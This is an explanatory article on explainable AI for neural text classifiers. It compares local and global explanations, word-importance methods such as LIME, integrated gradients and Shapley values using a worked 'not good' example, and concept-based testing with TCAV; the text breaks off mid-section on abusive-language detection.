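# Local and global explanations of neural models, and the case for explaining by concepts

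## What an explanation covers and what units it uses

A film-review classifier is a program that labels the text of a review as positive or negative. When the program is a neural network, it passes the text through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of numbers set during training. Anyone with access to the network can look at those numbers, but nobody can tell from them why a review got its label. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to give reasons people can follow.

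When the classifier labels a review negative, a person might ask why it did so for this review, or what it relies on in general. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) introduce their work with these two questions in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*. An answer about the single review might be the smallest change of wording that would turn the label to positive. An answer about the classifier in general might be a list of themes, such as plot and acting, on which its output depends. One of the classifiers they explained, a version of the language model BERT with extra training on IMDB movie reviews, labeled 89% of reviews correctly. For the other 11%, a person who asks why wants the cause of a mistake, which a sensible account of what makes a review negative will not give.

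### Local, class-level and global explanations

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation is an account of how a model behaves over all the inputs it is meant to be used on. A class-level explanation lies between them and covers all inputs of one class, such as all negative reviews.

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, distinguished local from global explanations in much the same way, and classified 46 of the 50 papers they reviewed as local. That count is now dated, and it was always skewed toward local explanations because they had searched for papers that justify single predictions. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes recent research as increasingly pursuing global explanations.

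Terms are used less consistently for the middle scope. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats explanations of groups of examples, such as the false positives of a certain class, as a separate category, but many researchers call class-level explanations global. Participants in the user study of *GnnXemplar* (2025), which concerns networks that classify the nodes of a graph, read that a global explanation gives the common reasoning for all nodes of one class. The difference is slight with only two labels, since two class-level explanations cover every review, but with twenty labels an explanation of one class leaves out most of what the model does.

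It also matters whether the true labels or the model's predictions determine which inputs belong to the class. *Guided by Stars* (2025), on time-series classifiers, builds its "global" formulas from training examples and their true labels so that the formulas reflect the class and not the model's biases. That is a reasonable way to describe a class, but someone who wants to understand the model needs an account of the inputs it assigns to the class, which differ from the inputs that truly belong there when the model makes errors.

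There is a formal version of the distinction between local and global. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, treat an explanation as a simple model that imitates the network on some region of the input space. Let f be the network, A the region, and T a candidate for the simple model, for instance a short list of rules, which accepts the same inputs as f. Write L(T, f, A) for the error T makes in imitating f on A, and Ω(T) for the complexity of T, such as its number of rules. Then T is an explanation of f on A if it meets two conditions:

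- L(T, f, A) ≤ (lowest error on A among all candidates) + ε
- Ω(T) ≤ κ

Here ε is a small tolerance and κ is the maximum complexity allowed. The set A determines the explanation's scope. For a local explanation at an input x₀, A is the closed ball {x : d(x, x₀) ≤ r} of all inputs within distance r of x₀. For a global explanation, A is the whole task-relevant region.

For reviews, d might be the number of words that differ between two texts. A ball of radius 2 around a review then contains that review and every version of it with one or two words changed. A rule such as "the word *slow* counts against the film" could match the network's predictions well in such a ball around a review of a thriller, but badly over all reviews, because some praise films for being slow.

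The condition on error requires only that T come close to the best candidate, which may itself be poor over a large region. A list of rules could therefore qualify as a global explanation and still disagree with the network quite often. For this reason, Fossemò and colleagues also measure fidelity, which is how closely T's outputs match the network's.

### Words and concepts

What an explanation covers does not determine the units it uses. For text, the usual unit is the word. Word importance is a number for each word of an input that measures how much the word contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th token (a word or piece of a word). The other unit that matters here is the concept, which for now means a theme, such as acting, that many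 reviews share and no single word captures.

An explanation's scope and its units are separate choices. Fossemò and colleagues imitate networks that predict which of two recipes a person will prefer. The data behind these networks group ingredients at three levels, so that spaghetti belongs to dry pasta, which belongs to pasta. Someone explaining such a network can choose how coarse the units are and, separately, which range of recipes to cover. For the film-review classifier, two scopes and two units give four combinations.

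| | Unit: words | Unit: concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope: one review (local)** | "In this review, the word *dull* did most to produce the negative label." | "In this review, the complaints about acting did most to produce the negative label." |
| **Scope: whole model (global)** | "Over all reviews, *dull*, *waste* and *superb* change the output most." | "Over all reviews, the model relies more on remarks about acting than on remarks about plot." |

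Researchers have mostly worked in two of the four cells, local explanations with words and global explanations with concepts, and the literature often treats these pairings as natural. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) classifies concept methods as global. Its example is TCAV, which measures how a chosen concept influences a chosen output class. TCAV is class-level by the definitions above, and the paper's taxonomy has no category for explaining one patient's slide by concepts. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) had criticized the same gap in image classification, where concept methods at the time gave every image in a class the same ranking of concepts.

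Global explanations can also use input features, and local explanations can use concepts. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* uses input features as the units of its global explanations. Its example is a model that decides on loans from age, income and debt-to-income ratio. Income may be enough to explain one applicant's result locally, because nearly everyone with that income gets the same decision. The global task is to find a set of features that determines the decision in this way across all applicants. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) discuss an explanation's scope and vocabulary under separate headings, and generate both local and global explanations from concepts for classifiers of celebrity photographs.

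### Activations and concept vectors

Because concepts, unlike words, are not visible in the input, researchers look for them inside the network. A network for text first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and then maps these vectors layer by layer into what *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls higher-level representations. An inner layer's activation is the vector it produces for an input. If two reviews have similar activations, the later layers will tend to treat them alike, even when the reviews share few words.

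Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, split the network in two at such a layer. The first part, Φ, maps an input x to its activation Φ(x), and the second part, h, maps the activation to a probability for each class, so the whole network computes h(Φ(x)). An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for a concept. Yeh and colleagues measure how close an input, or a part of it such as a phrase, is to the concept by taking the inner product of its activation with the concept vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

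In two dimensions, an activation of (0.6, 0.8) has inner product 0.6 with the concept vector (1, 0) and 0.8 with (0, 1), so it is closer to the second concept. Yeh and colleagues set inner products below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the input is not close to the concept.

This approach rests on the explicit assumption that concepts lie along a few directions of the activation space. These directions do not come with names. A person can choose a concept first, collect examples of it, and train a small classifier to find the direction that separates them from other inputs. Alternatively, they can start with a direction, look at the inputs that score highest along it, and try to say what those inputs share. Bjøru and colleagues note that directions found by an unlabelled search may be important to the model without being interpretable to people.

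In psychology, a concept is a mental category, but in these methods it is a direction or region of activation space that many examples share and that someone has given a human-readable meaning. A direction labelled "acting" may or may not match anyone's idea of acting, so the match has to be tested.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Researchers judge explanations of any scope and unit by several standards, including faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If the classifier relies on the "3/10" at the end of a review, an explanation that highlights the words *dull* and *lifeless* is plausible but unfaithful.

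Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible case. They also argued that people should not rate faithfulness by eye, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

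Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and so do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those outputs.

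Sun calls measuring faithfulness "an open validation problem" because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. Every test is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions vary between tasks and models. Sun's comparison of three forms of highlighting found that pairs of interacting phrases did best on most properties, but with a trade-off between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked. The evidence people would point to can differ from what the model uses, in practice as well as in thought experiments.

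Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with two tasks. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal first recorded how well people predicted without explanations, to isolate what the explanations added.

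That baseline is necessary because a person who judges every film review correctly will agree with an 89%-accurate classifier about 89% of the time, even knowing nothing about the classifier. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where they used language models in place of human participants. On IMDB reviews, the language models' predictions matched the correct label almost every time, with or without explanations. Half of the test cases were drawn from the classifier's mistakes, so always giving the correct label scores only 50%. The language models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones might make more use of the explanations.

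Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, follow earlier work in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model must predict the output from the explanation. Poché and colleagues distinguish the two and treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness. The second view seems safer for film reviews, because people can predict much of the model's output just by reading the review.

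### The argument for concepts

One argument for explaining by concepts is that people group many similar examples into concepts when they reason, so they should find an explanation made of concepts easier to understand than one made of scores for low-level features. Another is that concepts can describe how the model behaves as a whole, while feature scores describe one prediction at a time.

Yeh and colleagues make this argument for neural networks in general, and Zhao and colleagues make it for text, citing Tenenbaum's 1998 work for the claim that people group words into topics. The argument combines a claim about scope, that people need an account of the whole model, with a claim about units, that people understand concepts better than features. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, someone who dislikes explanations of single predictions could ask for a global list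 of important words, while someone who finds word scores hard to follow could ask which concepts mattered in one review.

The claim about units is also weaker for text than for images. Yeh and colleagues argue it most strongly against raw pixel values, which mean nothing individually. But words do have meaning, and Danilevsky and colleagues regard text features as inherently easier for people to interpret than features in general. A film-review classifier is therefore a harder test of the claim, because concepts have to be more helpful than words that readers already understand. The test also has to vary scope and unit separately. If people do better with global concepts than with local word scores, either difference could be the reason.

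## Explaining one prediction by the importance of its words

A list of word scores looks like a natural way to explain why a review got its label, but the methods for computing the scores measure different things, as a two-word review is enough to show. Suppose a classifier gives positive scores to praise and negative scores to complaints, and someone tries every version of the review "not good":

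| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| good | +2 |
| not good | −2 |

This classifier treats "good" as praise and "not good" as a complaint. Each method below explains the −2 by assigning a number to each of the two words.

### Leave-one-out

The most direct method is to delete a word and see how much the output changes. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of the i-th word as

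g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where x is the input, x₋ᵢ is the input without that word, and f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, the label it originally predicted. The same subtraction works on the scores in the table, where a negative result means that the word made the review more negative.

- "not": −2 − (+2) = −4
- "good": −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5

Removing "good" raises the score from −2 to −0.5, so the word counts against the film. The importance scores of the two words add up to −5.5, so they are not shares of the −2. The method also needs n extra runs of the model for a review of n words, which is slow for long texts.

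### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Because a network receives each word as a vector, its embedding, the gradient for a word is a vector too, and someone has to decide how to turn it into one score. Marasović, in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, lists three options: adding up its entries, taking its length, or taking its inner product with the embedding. The last option is gradient times input:

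aᵢ = eᵢ · ∂F/∂eᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word and F is the output. This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the output changes along a straight line. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the words. Feng and colleagues used it as a fast substitute for leave-one-out, and it chose the same words for removal as an exhaustive search did.

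The four scores in the table do not determine what the classifier does between them, so the example needs one more assumption. Let s and t, each between 0 and 1, be the strengths at which the network receives "not" and "good". The simplest function that reproduces the table is

F(s, t) = −0.5s + 2t − 3.5st

At the full review, where s = t = 1, the slope is −0.5 − 3.5 = −4 for "not" and 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 for "good". These match the leave-one-out scores because F is linear in each word separately. Real networks usually are not linear in this way, so the two methods can give different scores.

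Gradients fail to show an input's importance where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path instead of reading it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information, to the input x:

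IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input goes from the baseline to its full value. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

For "not good", both words gain strength together, so s = t = α. The slope for "good" is 2 − 3.5α, which is positive until α reaches about 0.57, then negative, and averages +0.25. The slope for "not" is −0.5 − 3.5α, which averages −2.25. The scores now add up to −2, and in general they add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but concept researchers use that word for something else, so "sum rule" is a safer name. They find that, in practice, 20 to 300 points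 along the path approximate the integral to within 5%.

The user still has to choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. No real text has all-zero embeddings, though, so the path passes through inputs that the model will never receive in use.

The straight path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also obey the sum rule, and that the only property they may lose is symmetry, the requirement that features with identical roles and values get identical scores. If "not" reaches full strength before "good" starts to rise, "not" scores −0.5 and "good" scores −1.5. If "good" goes first, "not" scores −4 and "good" scores +2, which also adds up to −2.

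### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For text, the procedure is:

1. Make many versions of the review by deleting random sets of words.
2. Run the classifier on each version.
3. Give each version a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
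4. Choose at most K words, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the presence or absence of those words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores. The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered review, z′ is a list marking each word as present (1) or absent (0) in z, f is the classifier, g is the linear model, and D is the distance from the original review x. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and therefore how local the explanation is.

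The choice of weights can change the sign of a score. If a linear model with a constant term is fitted to all four versions of "not good" with equal weights, the scores are −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good". With a weight of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, the scores are −3.3 and −0.8. As the weight of the empty text shrinks to zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of −4 and −1.5.

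With equal weights, the linear model is also off by 0.875 on each of the four scores, a large error for scores that range from −2 to +2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits on the altered texts and showing the result to the user. They also consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in how LIME produces its explanations.

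### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs. Instead of picking one order in which to add the words, this method averages over all orders. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the set of all n words, S runs over the sets of words that exclude i, and v(S) is the classifier's score for a text with only the words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. Two words have only two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

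- "not": ½(−0.5 − 0) + ½(−2 − 2) = −2.25
- "good": ½(2 − 0) + ½(−2 + 0.5) = +0.25

These Shapley values equal the integrated gradients only because of the function chosen for the example. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it alone limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. They consider the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

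Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Even a ten-word review has 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 subsets, so for longer texts people estimate the average from a sample. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect the scores may contain artifacts, because many of the partial inputs look unlike anything in the training data.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −4 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
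| Gradient times input | −4 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |
| LIME, closer texts weighted more | −3.3 | −0.8 | −4.1 |
| LIME, equal weights | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |
| Shapley values | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |

These numbers are all calculated correctly. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" when "not" is present, while the Shapley value averages that effect (−1.5) with the effect of "good" on its own (+2). Still, someone who sees "good" marked as positive in "not good" could easily conclude that the classifier missed the negation.

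### What word scores leave out

The interaction between the two words is −2 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3.5. It is the most important fact about how this classifier scores the review, but neither word's score shows it. A second classifier that gives −2.25 to "not", +0.25 to "good" and −2 to "not good" just adds up the words and does not account for negation, yet its Shapley values are identical to those of the first. The problem gets worse with longer texts, since a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets and only n word scores.

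Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features. This is a serious omission for language, because Sun and colleagues considered it unclear how neural models handle negation and other ways of combining words. Scoring pairs of phrases, as in Sun's comparison, recovers some of the missing information but makes the explanation longer.

Word scores also don't show which sense of a word the model used. A high positive score for "killer" in a review of a thriller could mean that the classifier recognized praise, as in "a killer soundtrack", or that it learned that people who review thrillers tend to like them. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, represents a text as a bag of words, so even the two uses of "good" in "a good cast but not a good film" share a single score.

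A word's importance score in one text also does not carry over to other texts. "Good" lowers the score of "not good" by 1.5 but raises the score of an empty text by 2. Averaging a word's importance over many reviews summarizes its effect more broadly, but it combines cases where the word raises the score with cases where it lowers it.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues tested whether words with low scores are unimportant. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. If the scores are a good guide, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter. They tried it on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about an image (VQA). To find the shortest possible inputs, they also searched over several of the least important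 words at each step.

The inputs often shrank to one or two words. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still gave the right answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The remaining words were generally not the ones that the usual heatmaps highlight.

To check whether the short inputs still made sense to people, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 correctly answered examples per task and showed the original and reduced versions to separate groups of crowd workers. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. Workers choosing between a reduced SQuAD question and one with words deleted at random preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

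The problem lies partly in the models. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model assigned the lowest importance to "Broncos". Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model stayed confident in its answer. The low score was therefore correct, and Feng and colleagues call this "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself". When they trained the models to be less certain about reduced inputs, the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

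They also found that the importance scores themselves can be unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single word that supposedly mattered little changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A heatmap that changes this much describes little beyond one exact wording.

These models date from 2018 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis but give no figures. The underlying difficulty applies regardless of a model's age, because leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all depend on how a model responds to texts with missing words, and those responses may have little to do with how it processes whole sentences.

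### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often methods conflict on real text. Their model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, and it sorted news into four topics with about 91% accuracy. They explained its predictions on 7,600 test texts with six methods:

- LIME
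- KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets
- the plain gradient
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input

For each pair of methods, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. Feature agreement is the share of these words that both lists contain. Rank agreement counts only words with the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. Both rank measures were below 0.1 for most pairs.

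Rank agreement is very strict, so a low score can exaggerate how much two explanations differ. If two lists hold the same 11 words in the same order, except that one list moves the last word to the top, every word changes position and rank agreement is zero. Feature agreement is a better guide to whether two heatmaps would look alike. It was 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, one of the closer pairs, so their lists differed on about four of the 11 words.

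Some disagreement is to be expected because the methods measure different quantities, but it is still a practical problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 21 of them had often run into disagreements. In a separate online study of how people resolve these disagreements, they reported that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, but this figure comes from only 14 respondents. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring a favourite algorithm; five had no way to decide; and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

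Explanation methods might agree more when they score larger units. In the image results, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. But the methods differed as well as the units, so this is weak evidence that grouping features produces agreement.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that users do not have to choose between conflicting heatmaps. Agreement does not show that the heatmaps are faithful, since two methods can agree and both be misleading.

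### Impossibility results

Although the methods disagree, one of them could still be right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that obey the sum rule and are linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the common implementation of Shapley values, meet both conditions. Leave-one-out and the plain gradient do not obey the sum rule, so the theorem does not cover them.

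The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls as the feature increases. The user sees only the scores and has to choose between the two possibilities. Call the user's success rate on the least favourable rising model the specificity, and on the least favourable falling model the sensitivity. Then, for any rule the user might follow,

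specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so the scores cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

Under the sum rule, a feature can get the same score in two models even if a slight increase in it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Suppose each model has a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily and passes through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs differ from their baseline value by 1, so the score must be 1 in both cases. The slope at x = 1 is positive for A and negative for B, but the score depends on the whole change from the baseline.

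This worst-case result assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to include such pairs. Neural networks of moderate size are, but training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

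Bilodeau and colleagues ran no experiments on text, and the theorem applies to text only in part. It covers integrated gradients over embeddings, which vary continuously. The proof does not cover features that are simply present or absent, as words are in LIME and in Shapley values for words. A simpler way to find out what happens without a word is to delete it and run the model again. They recommend this approach in general, defining the question first and then querying the model as often as necessary. In one of their examples with ten continuous features, detecting a small sensitivity with over 90% reliability took roughly 20,000 queries.

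*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a different limit. It argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In film reviews, "dull" and "boring" might be such a pair, and two equally accurate classifiers could rely on different ones. A computer has checked a formal version of the paper's proofs, which is good evidence that the theorem follows from its definitions, but those definitions may not match what a user needs from a ranking.

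### The case for a narrower question

Defenders of local scores can reply that critics often expect too much of these scores. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote from the start that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature can matter for one input and not in general. On this view, a local score should be able to change with the wording. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the simplest method, the plain gradient, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough.

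The reply works best for methods that measure the effect of a specific change to the input. The leave-one-out score of −1.5 for "good" is exactly the effect of adding that word to "not". The Shapley value of +0.25 does not correspond to any single edit of the review, so calling it local does not make clear what it is for. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, but Marasović points out that such a change need not mean anything, so this measurement may not be useful for text.

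Word scores have also helped people find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of a single post was enough to raise suspicion, because it highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data confirmed the suspicion, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Word scores seem safest when used as leads to check by other means.

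### Word importance for generated text

A classifier has one label to explain, but a language model that writes a sentence makes a prediction for every token. Each prediction depends on the input x and on the tokens already written:

p(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Computing word importance separately for each factor gives a table with a row for each input word and a column for each output token. Explaining the logarithm of the whole product instead gives a single list, which is easier to read but doesn't show which input word affected which part of the answer.

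Sundararajan and colleagues made such a table in 2017 for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. Integrated gradients attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". They judged that the results made intuitive sense, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Translation is also an easy case, because anyone who knows both languages can tell which words should match, but readers have no such reference for a long answer to an open question.

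Deletion tests are also harder to define for generated text. After removing a word from the prompt, one can measure how much less probable the original answer has become, or let the model write a new answer and compare the two. A word could matter a lot by one measure and little by the other, for example if the new answer is a paraphrase of the original.

Highlighting can also fail because the reason for an answer is not in the input. Marasović gives the example of a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, to which the answer is "air". The reason is that a frisbee is a disc designed to skim through the air, and no word in the question expresses that.

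## Testing a model for a concept that people define

Word scores cannot easily show whether a film-review classifier relies on remarks about acting, because reviewers describe acting in many words. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a method for answering such questions about an already trained model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image classifiers. The user supplies examples of a concept, and the method estimates whether moving the model's activations toward that concept would raise the score of a chosen class. The concept does not have to be one of the model's labels or come from its training data.

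### How TCAV works

To test whether "acting" matters to the class of negative reviews, the user takes these steps:

1. Collect texts about acting, and a second set of random texts.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the acting side. This is the concept vector, v.
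5. For each negative review, compute how fast the score for "negative" rises as the activation moves in the direction of v.
6. Report the fraction of the reviews for which it rises.

As before, Φ(x) is the activation for input x, and hₖ gives the later layers' score for class k. Step 5 computes a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [hₖ(Φ(x) + εv) − hₖ(Φ(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(Φ(x)) · v

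The TCAV score for the class is then

TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

where Xₖ is the set of inputs with label k.

Suppose that the layer has only two numbers, that the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and that there are four negative reviews.

| Review | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. If the third gradient were (10, −10), its sensitivity would be −2. The score would stay at 0.75, but the mean sensitivity would fall from 0.425 to −0.025.

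A TCAV score therefore summarizes local explanations: each S(x) explains one review in terms of a concept, and the score is the share of reviews for which S(x) is positive. The score does not depend on the size of S(x), so a score of 0.75 does not mean that acting accounts for 75% of the model's output, and a concept with a tiny positive effect on every review scores 1.

Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) does this by averaging the sensitivities over the inputs that the model assigns to the class. These inputs suit an explanation of the model better than inputs chosen by their true labels. However, one review with a steep gradient can outweigh all the others in the mean, as the third review does here.

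### The significance test

Any two sets of texts will produce a vector, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect when a concept is unrelated to the class. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which halves the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. In one layer of an image network, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

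With R runs, a mean score T̄ and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (T̄ − 0.5) / (s / √R)

For a mean of 0.52, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 500 runs, t is about 4.5, well above the corrected threshold of about 2.2 at the 5% level. With this many runs, a concept can pass the test even if it raises the class score for barely more than half of the inputs. Passing also does not show that the concept examples were well chosen, because every run uses the same ones.

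Kim and colleagues found the scores useful for examining a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network also tended to mistake grade 1 for grade 2, so the score suggested a cause for a known error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight. In their controlled experiment with captioned photographs, the scores tracked what the networks relied on.

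### An application to abusive language

The same procedure works for text, where the concept might be a new kind of abuse. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) studies whether classifiers trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic recognize the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. Some of this abuse is explicit and contains insults or profanity, while the rest is implicit, such as a tweet insisting that the virus be named after Wuhan.

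Their classifiers were built on the language model RoBERTa, and they defined each concept by 100 hand-picked tweets. When they fitted a linear classifier as in step 3, the results depended so heavily on the random tweets that they were not reproducible. They therefore left out the random tweets and computed 1,000 vectors per concept, each the average activation of five concept tweets. They measured sensitivity on 2,000 random tweets, not just abusive ones, and got these mean scores for the class "abusive":

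| Classifier's training data | Explicit abuse | Implicit abuse, first source | Implicit abuse, second source | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Tweets about East Asia in the pandemic | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

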